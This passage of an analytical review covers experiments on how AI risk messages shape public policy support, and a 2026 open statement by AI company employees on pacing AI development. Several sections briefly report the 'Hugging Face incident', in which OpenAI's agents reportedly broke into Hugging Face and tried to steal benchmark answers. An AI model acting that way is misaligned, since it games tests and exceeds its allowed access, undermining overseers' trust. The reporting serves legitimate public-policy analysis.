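The effects on policy preferences also seem to have faded. When 2,991 of the participants answered again a couple of months later, the groups no longer differed significantly. But if the groups were about equal in size, each had around 750 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 7 points. An effect that had shrunk from 6.7 points to 3 would probably have gone undetected. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government in the meantime might also have masked any lasting effect of a short text about robots.

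Battiston and colleagues used statements that differed in whether AI would be good or bad for workers and in what a politician promised to do about it. Like Menon and Zhang, they did not test gradual against sudden change.

They also describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others that may be more relevant to pace. Workers watched videos of a language model doing the task they performed most often. This changed their support for restrictive policies such as AI regulation and an automation tax, but not for ordinary redistribution. Viewers don't have to trust a forecast to believe a video of what AI can already do, so the video avoids the credibility problem of a 2026 forecast. Perhaps people respond more to learning that AI can already do some of their work than to a predicted date, though no study has compared the two directly.

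*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a registered plan for another trial, which would show each of 1,500 people one of three educational videos. One explains how technology can substitute for human labour, another how it can complement labour and raise wages, and the control video covers the Coase theorem, an unrelated economic idea about bargaining. Half the participants would also get a reminder to think about advances in AI before they answer.

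This trial's outcomes include an index of support for AI regulation, so it is more relevant to safety measures than a study of retraining alone. But its videos vary how technology affects workers, not how fast it advances. With about 500 people per video, the trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 or more, so it could miss one as large as the pessimistic statement's. The registry lists no results yet.

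### What people already expected

A forecast can only change someone's mind if it differs from what they already believe, and the 2030 forecast may not have been news to many of Menon and Zhang's participants. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that US adults surveyed in 2023 typically expected both human-level AI and superintelligence within five years.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a more detailed survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. According to its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The survey defined expert-level AI as AI that works independently and matches skilled experts at tasks such as running a research project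 or diagnosing patients.

People were much less convinced that one would quickly lead to the other. The polling firm Bryson Gillette's full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that few respondents expected this, even though they had just read that many AI researchers believed the step could take "months or even weeks". A good part of the public therefore seems to expect AI to arrive soon but takeoff to be fairly slow.

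Reading about a rapid transition evidently didn't convince most survey respondents. But everyone read the same description, so we can't tell whether even fewer would have expected a rapid transition without it.

These beliefs also depend heavily on the question and the country. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the American public gave only an 18% chance that rapid progress would best describe AI by the end of 2030. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) asked 1,026 people in Sweden in 2024 whether AI would ever lead to machines that could do every kind of job as well as people. Only 28.4% thought so, and most of them expected it to take more than 20 years.

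Yet 33.9% of the same Swedish sample expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, more than expected AI to match humans at work. These answers aren't strictly contradictory, since a machine could be dangerous without being able to do every human job, but they suggest that many people don't share forecasters' picture of AI advancing from one level to the next. A message about a "fast takeoff" may mean little to someone who has never thought of superintelligence as the step after human-level AI.

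### When most people already agree

Support for safety measures was also high to begin with. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

The institute has an interest in these results, and respondents had read about AI's risks and benefits before answering, which may have raised the 64% figure. But other pollsters find similar attitudes. The Institute for Family Studies tried to word its questions neutrally, and its report, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, also found that most Americans support robust regulation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing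 too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

High initial support limits what any message can add, because it can only win over people who don't already agree. Suppose a message persuades 15% of the people who don't yet support a measure and puts nobody off. The table shows how much support rises, and how many people an experiment needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise:

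| Support before | Support after | Increase | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 49% | 9 points | About 475 |
| 64% | 69.4% | 5.4 points | About 1,190 |
| 80% | 83% | 3 points | About 2,630 |

The message is equally persuasive in every row, but an experiment with 610 people per group would probably detect its effect only in the first. The people who remain unconvinced may also be harder to persuade than average, which would make the increases even smaller.

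But the share can still rise above 64%. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, demand for intervention also started at 64%, and the pessimistic statement raised it by 6.7 points, equal to about a fifth of the people who had not already wanted intervention. The optimistic statement lowered demand by only 2.6 points, even though demand had far more room to fall than to rise, so the size of the effect clearly depends on more than the room for change.

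High support on a yes-or-no question can also hide weak or confused preferences. More of Bryson Gillette's respondents supported regulating AI "like software" than supported an immediate pause. Since at least 64% supported each, at least 28% must have supported both, even though governments rarely stop companies from developing software until they prove it safe. Some of these people probably just wanted the government to do something.

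Pollsters could learn more by asking what people would give up for a pause. Most adults in the AP-NORC poll also called economic growth highly important, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Someone can want human control, growth and innovation, but a pause forces a choice between them. A near date or a sudden takeoff might affect that choice more than it affects support for a pause in principle, but none of these experiments asked participants to choose.

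## Experiments on warnings and reassurance about AI

Menon and Zhang varied little more than a date, but most real messages about AI combine several elements. "The Gentle Singularity" mixes a forecast with reassurance about family life, and a campaign video might combine extinction, job losses and a demand for new laws. Several research teams have tested messages more like these, and their results seem to contradict each other. Warnings of extinction raise concern in one study but rank last in another.

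### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Lennard and other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

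Participants in three groups saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read about threats to humanity's survival, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points.

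One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, which would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, people who had read the existential headlines gave ratings 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, though a small one is possible.

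Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence about what individuals worry about just after reading a headline. But the critics often argue that newspapers and legislatures have limited time, so a hearing about extinction takes the place of one about biased hiring software. The experiments can't test this because Hoes and Gilardi asked everyone about both kinds of risk.

Participants thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe, but rated the two as about equally serious if they happened. This is strange if the catastrophe threatens humanity's survival. Perhaps people didn't really imagine it, or the top of the scale left no room to rate it higher. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate shouldn't treat the two kinds of risk as "either-or".

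### From one sentence to a news article

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey experiment with 1,936 US adults in March 2020, funded by the Charles Koch Foundation. One group read a "social progress" sentence about AI making people safer and solving many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" sentence warning that AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a control group read neither.

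Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one and 2.50 in the control group. The difference between the two sentence groups was small (d = 0.17), and neither differed significantly from the control group. With about 480 people in each group, though, a difference half that size would usually not have reached significance.

Some participants also saw pictures, which had no clear effect by themselves but had more effect when combined with the sentences. Support was 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of Alexa and Siri, and 2.22 among those who saw the frightening sentence with images of killer AIs from the films *The Terminator* and *Avengers*.

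In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans took part in an experiment funded by Georgia State University and published in *Science Communication* in 2025. Participants read either a positive or a negative mock news article about AI, except for a control group, which read only a definition of AI. Both articles were just over 400 words long and covered health, jobs, public safety and education. For example, the positive article promised teaching tailored to each student, while the negative one warned that students might no longer learn to write.

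The negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's impact on daily life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and the positive one raised them by 0.40. The articles had smaller effects on the importance people gave to federal regulation. The negative article raised it by 0.21 points (a d of roughly 0.12, inferred from the p-value), and the positive one had no significant effect.

Readers of the negative article also agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI. This question was the study's closest measure of support for a slowdown.

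The study's design might have exaggerated these differences. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't screen the control group this way because it had no article to read. The remaining readers may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group.

### Reassurance about AI's energy use

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested reassurance on a narrower subject, AI's effect on energy use, with 2,142 Americans. The positive messages described how AI can save energy, especially in buildings, and the negative ones compared AI's energy use to that of whole countries. Each message came from either a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read nothing. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council supported the work.

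The table shows by how many points each message raised or lowered the answers, compared with the control group. The scales for the first two questions run from −100 to 100.

| Question | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for more environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

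Brodeur and colleagues report in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the evidence is weak. When they combined the scientist's and journalist's versions, the p-value was 0.069, even with a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it checks only for a change in the predicted direction. Only the journalist's version was significant by itself.

Both messages changed beliefs about five times as much as they changed support for regulation. Support for the subsidy changed more, at least after the positive message, probably because the message and the subsidy were both about saving energy in buildings. People may find it easier to connect a message to a policy when the policy addresses exactly what they just read about. If so, a warning about AI building its own successors might raise support for a limit on automated research more than support for regulation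 in general.

These experiments suggest that a warning increases support for government action by a little over 0.1 standard deviations. The effect was roughly 0.11 for the negative environmental messages (d estimated from the p-value), 0.12 for the mock article and 0.14 for the pessimistic politician in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. Reassurance had a smaller effect in all three. An optimistic essay from a company probably makes readers more hopeful about AI without much reducing their support for regulating it.

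### What campaigners have tested

Campaigners want the public to act, so they mostly test which message to use. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants saw sets of four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Each participant did this 15 times. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

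Its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They worry about extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. They recommend mobilising people around jobs and children first, hoping that the resulting audits and safety tests will also protect against catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign might produce only shallow fixes, such as parental controls on chatbots.

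You can't tell from a ranking whether a message works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12% of readers to write to a politician, and one about extinction would persuade 9%. The extinction message would lose most comparisons even though it is three-quarters as effective. One message would also rank first if neither persuaded anyone, and the test had no control group to distinguish these cases. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be better at getting attention than at getting people to act.

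*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, suggests that warnings of catastrophe can become more convincing. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious ran two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. The summary does not list a sponsor or the number of participants.

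In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to justify concern about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models were trying to steal the answers to a benchmark, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

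This is plausible, and it would explain why existential risk did so badly in October 2025, nine months before the incident. But Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it made other changes to the script that could also have helped. The second version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising.

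FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on much larger experiments, with 7,867 US adults. The institute, a non-profit that advises advocates on communication, chose the messages with help from partners who work on AI in the public interest. The messages were about biased data and corporate accountability rather than catastrophe. The institute ran the surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, when few people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, but did not publish the results until May 2026.

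The FrameWorks Institute recommends moving away from stories about "inevitable harms" and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. This advice could matter for discontinuous framing, because people who hear about an unstoppable takeoff may conclude that no law will help. The institute asked people whether society could reduce bias in AI, but they might answer very differently if asked the same question about superintelligence.

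### A packet of warnings and a talk at Harvard

Two studies measured people's opinions before and after a strong warning. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 97 Americans read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet, several pages of published articles about severe AI risks. The US National Science Foundation and the South Korean government helped fund this study.

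The researchers reported Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they stayed the same. Belief that AI is good for society fell, and the Bayes factor of about 147,000 is overwhelming evidence of a change. Confidence that testing can make AI safe also fell, with a factor of 37. The results were inconclusive for the belief that people could lose control of AI.

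The fall in confidence suggests that using a frightening message to argue for mandatory tests could weaken the argument, because the message may also convince people that tests don't work. But participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so the second set may have prompted more doubt. The question about society was the same both times.

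The other study took place at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

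Respondents' average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but this was a shift of only one range among the seven that respondents could choose from. The share who wanted the risk to be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

The study had no control group, so it can't show that the argument itself changed anyone's mind. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt pressure to agree with him. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 didn't complete the second or couldn't be matched to it, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote the study.

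Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates after the talk and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that experts found the talk unconvincing, but it makes sense that an argument would have less effect on people who already know it.

### Pace is one ingredient among many

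None of these studies can isolate the effect of describing AI progress as gradual or sudden. The Doomsday packet, for example, describes "rapid and unpredictable" progress, compares AI to nuclear weapons and adds that the clock is ticking. A reader might respond to the speed, the size of the danger or the demand for immediate action. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction and about bias differ in subject, severity, likelihood and how distant the harm seems. The environmental messages are hardly about pace. Public reactions to company essays such as Wang's are also hard to attribute to pace alone.

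If a whole warning changes policy support by about 0.12 standard deviations, changing only the pace of AI progress it describes might change support by half as much. Researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06. The effect of pace could also be larger than that of the whole warning, since some parts of a warning may weaken the effect of others. For example, a reader who rejects a warning because the idea of extinction seems absurd might have accepted a milder one about fast change.

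### Concern, policy support and action

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they measured different outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi found that existential warnings make people see catastrophe as more possible than people who read nothing do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that people expect other warnings to be more likely to make them act. Both can be true, because the first study compared people's beliefs with those of a control group, while the second measured their preference between messages.

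People don't have to worry about catastrophe to support AI policies, either. In the first round of dial tests, participants who worried about catastrophic risks and those who didn't both supported six measures, including government tests of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Someone can want companies to report accidents because they are concerned about scams or privacy. A majority of Americans also supported strict regulation before hearing any of these messages.

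Two experiments on risks other than AI show that how close a risk feels and people's policy attitudes can change by different amounts. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a story with an AI system about how a distant risk would affect their own lives. The risk was a cut in science funding that delayed a medical appointment in one experiment (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites in the other (894 people). Compared with reading an expert's story, writing made the risk feel closer by similar amounts in both experiments (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations), but policy attitudes changed by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites.

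Making a risk feel personal can affect policy support a lot or a little, depending on the subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the issue is less polarising. They also switched to policy questions that left more room for support to rise, which may explain part of the difference. AI regulation could resemble either subject. Many people know little about it, which should make their views easier to change, but support is already high.

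Whether people who support a policy will act on it is just as uncertain. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group chatted with a model about something neutral. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

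The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. When the models focused on facts about the issue, they were among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few versions, a moderate correlation could still exist, but the most persuasive message won't necessarily bring the most people to a protest.

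Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who had. This matters for AI because many people already say they want a pause. A warning could lead some of them to write to a politician, and this main effect would not show up in opinion polls.

### Who is speaking

In the environmental experiment, it made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Of the many outcomes measured, only people's desire for an AI-enabled fridge differed significantly. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so the two speakers were rather alike. With roughly 430 people per group, Brodeur and colleagues could also have missed a difference smaller than about 0.19 standard deviations.

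Speakers differ much more in the real debate. When an AI executive warns about AI, some listeners see an expert with inside knowledge and others see a salesman. The first round of dial tests fits this, since the same three executives were more convincing to liberals than to conservatives. However, Engagious didn't test the same warning with other speakers, so conservatives may have doubted the message rather than the people giving it.

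A better experiment would attribute the same warning to a chief executive, an engineer who had resigned or an independent scientist, then compare readers' support for a specific safety measure. If the scientist's warning had an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and the executive's an effect of 0.1, researchers would need about 1,570 readers per speaker to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

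### Competing messages and lasting effects

People rarely hear only one side of the argument about AI. Bingaman and colleagues tried to imitate this by having one group read both sentences. That group's support for AI averaged 2.55, which was between the averages for the two single sentences, as one would expect if their effects partly cancelled out, but not significantly different from either. In the dial tests, a script full of optimistic claims about AI persuaded few people, though a well-funded industry campaign could probably write a better one. Participants doubted the promised miracles in health and food production, and did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem.

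The order of the messages may also matter. In experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman found that when people received opposing messages days or weeks apart, most gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the first had faded. If an executive warns about AI in September and publishes an optimistic essay in November, the essay might influence many readers much more than the warning.

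The experiments on AI provide little evidence about how long effects last. Bingaman and colleagues measured only immediate effects, as did the Doomsday packet study. Battiston and colleagues could no longer detect effects on policy preferences after a couple of months. Repeated warnings, or an event that stays in the news, might have longer-lasting effects.

It matters less that the effect of a message fades if people act on it immediately. A petition signature still counts if the signer loses interest a week later. But a company that relies on a reassuring essay needs readers to stay reassured until the legislature votes.

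## The 2026 statement by AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public statement about the speed of AI progress. Unlike most of the people in the experiments described earlier, they have special knowledge of AI. They also have some influence over how fast it advances, because their employers can't easily replace them.

### What the signatories asked for

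In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models ask the US government to support an international effort to create the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and the government could grant their request without delaying any training runs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

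Some news reports made the request sound stronger than it was. For example, ABC7 Los Angeles used the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), although the article quotes the actual request.

The signatories describe progress as likely to accelerate. They write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, and that capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They don't give a date or predict a jump, so people who expect Altman's smooth curve and people who expect more abrupt change could both sign the statement. Its framing is still partly discontinuous, because the signatories warn that experience with today's systems may not be enough to control later ones.

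People can support this request without being sure that AI progress will accelerate sharply. Someone who sees only a 10% chance of runaway acceleration may oppose a slowdown but still want a way to slow down, just as people who don't expect a fire buy an extinguisher. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, comments that pacing may never be necessary, but that "it cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis".

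The word "pace" probably helped attract signatures too. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that people could sign without endorsing an immediate pause or a particular view of extinction, and that many of them would not have signed if the statement had said "stop". Nate Soares of MIRI wanted the signatories to say that society may need to stop before automated research "accelerates out of control". He also thought that phrases such as "security measures" made superintelligence sound like an ordinary problem. Neither cites a test in which employees saw different versions of the statement.

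### Seventy comments

A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the day of publication contains 1,134 signatures and 70 comments. The comments vary much more than the statement does:

| Signatory | Description of progress | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | A critical point, like a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" | A coordinated slowdown |
| Micah Carroll, OpenAI | New models that significantly raise the stakes every couple of weeks | Possibly an international slowdown or an indefinite ban, in the near future |
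| Nicholas Joseph, Anthropic | Models do more of the work every month | The ability to slow down |
| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | Not dangerous yet, but possibly within a couple of years | The option to slow down |
| Danny Sawyer, Google | None | Careful planning, because pacing could do more harm than good |
| Anonymous, Meta | "Unpredictable, non-linear leaps" | "A proactive approach to pacing" |

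The commenters who describe jumps in AI progress don't always make the strongest demands. Gao describes jumps and makes strong demands, but the anonymous Meta employee also expects leaps and asks for much less. Carroll describes a stream of increasingly dangerous models and is the only commenter to mention an indefinite ban. A few comments can't rule out a link between framing and demands, but they show that people can want drastic measures without predicting a sudden break.

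Competition comes up more often than discontinuity. At least 18 of the 70 commenters mention a race or competitors. Many of them seem to think their own company is moving too fast and can't safely slow down by itself.

### From the Hugging Face incident to the resignations

The statement came in the middle of an eventful summer:

- **4 June:** Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
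- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.
- **28 July:** The statement appeared with Amodei's signature, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. On a podcast the same day, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".
- **29 July:** Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language.
- **September:** Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 8th, and Josh Engels announced on the 13th that he was leaving Google DeepMind. Joe Benton left Anthropic at about the same time. Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman agreed.

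The organisers of the statement had probably started before the Hugging Face incident was disclosed, because a week is very little time to write a text, discuss it with OpenAI and collect over a thousand signatures. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder. The incident could still have persuaded people to sign something they would otherwise have ignored. Nolan reports that it seems to have caused widespread alarm inside the companies, but only one of the 70 commenters, a data engineer at Meta named Walker Smith, mentions the incident.

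Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* notes that three chief executives, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg, had not endorsed the statement, and neither had their companies.

### How many employees signed

The AI researcher Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees that LinkedIn listed for each company:

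| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These shares are rough, since LinkedIn counts anyone who names a company as their employer. Google's share is especially doubtful because the 199 signatories include people outside its AI laboratory, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, while the headcount of 10,219 is far too low for the whole company. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) puts the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at nearly 200,000, which would make the share 0.1%.

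More people signed later, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded a total of 1,324. Even if all of them worked at these three companies, they would make up about 5% of their combined staff.

The shares are minimum estimates of support, because some employees who agreed with the statement may not have signed it: they may never have seen it, disliked a phrase in it or worried about their manager's reaction. Of the 1,134 people on the saved list, 267 withheld their names.

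Many people who expected fast progress didn't sign the statement. In Anthropic's August survey, about 1,200 employees said they expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, more than twice the number who had signed by the evening of 28 July.

An employer's approval may matter more. In February, Axios counted more than 160 signatories from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on a letter about limits to the military use of AI. The pacing statement had 191 signatories from Google and 330 from OpenAI on its first day. OpenAI had endorsed the pacing statement and Google hadn't, which could explain why only OpenAI's number was much higher than in February. But the letters were about different subjects, the February count was early, and the July incident involved OpenAI's own models.

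### Coxon on OpenAI and Anthropic

Coxon had also signed the statement, six weeks before he resigned. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The news site CTech quotes his explanation of why they continue. He wrote that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first.

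This fits the signature rates, since Anthropic's was about three times OpenAI's. But it is one person's impression, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He left two months before he would have received any of its shares. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners under pressure.

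If Coxon is right about Anthropic, a more frightening description of AI won't necessarily make employees want to slow down. Someone who believes that superintelligence is close and rivals are reckless can reasonably conclude that a careful company should hurry. Coxon said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped justify pushing ahead. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon's colleagues described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity", which could equally encourage people to stop or to work harder.

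Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic after Coxon left, although they seem to have had similar views of the risk.

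A new description of AI doesn't easily explain Engels's departure from Google DeepMind either. He had long thought the chance of losing control of AI was above 20% (刘, 2026, *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*), and recent incidents made him more worried. He and Benton both went to METR. Benton wanted to inform the public from outside the companies, and pointed out that people learned of the Hugging Face incident only because the agents had reached the public internet.

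Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before, so the message alone can't explain why Coxon's post spread.

### "Right to Warn" in 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to let employees criticise them over risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns and not to retaliate. They were also more explicit about the danger than the 2026 signatories, warning of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", as the New York Post (2024) reported.

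The 2026 statement leaves out extinction and attracted about 90 times as many signatures as the 2024 letter. At least three people, Neel Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, signed both. The milder wording may not explain the increase, because AI had also become far more capable in the meantime and the two documents made different requests. The 2024 letter accused companies of having "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and the signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the 2026 statement, so a junior researcher there could sign it at very little risk.

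Colleagues' signatures can also greatly affect how many people sign, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed with a simple model in 1978. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, all equally worried about AI. Fifty would sign a statement whatever anyone else did, another 100 would sign once they saw 50 names, and another 200 once they saw 150. The statement ends up with 350 signatures. If ten of the first 50 don't sign, it gets only 40, even though nobody's opinion of AI has changed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

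The description of progress may also reflect employees' beliefs more than it shapes them. Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic and sees models take over more of the work each month. His colleague Alex Cloud wrote his own code a year earlier and now gives Claude instructions. Neither needs to read a statement to know that AI is speeding up AI research. They had inside information, the incident was recent, their colleagues were signing and they chose to take part. Nobody can separate the effect of the wording from these other factors.

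### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had signed the statement, and Wang had commented that "we need to have a real slowdown option". But more than 300 of their colleagues had also signed, with the company's endorsement, so signing is unlikely to be why the three were dismissed.

OpenAI first told The Wall Street Journal that the three researchers had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both sides' later accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said the decisions "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told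 he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. If their former colleagues can't tell either, the uncertainty could itself discourage them, because an employee who doesn't know exactly what the company forbids will probably avoid anything close to it.

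The three wrote that they feared "internal and external communications" about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, employees might keep signing statements that their company supports but tell outside evaluators less about specific models, and the public would learn less about why employees are worried.

Former employees had already made similar complaints. In Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is a critic's account, and the effect is hard to measure because people who stay silent rarely say why.

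### Surveys of employees and researchers

Anthropic's staff survey and the forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected record what employees expected. They don't test framing, because neither study gave different groups different descriptions of AI progress.

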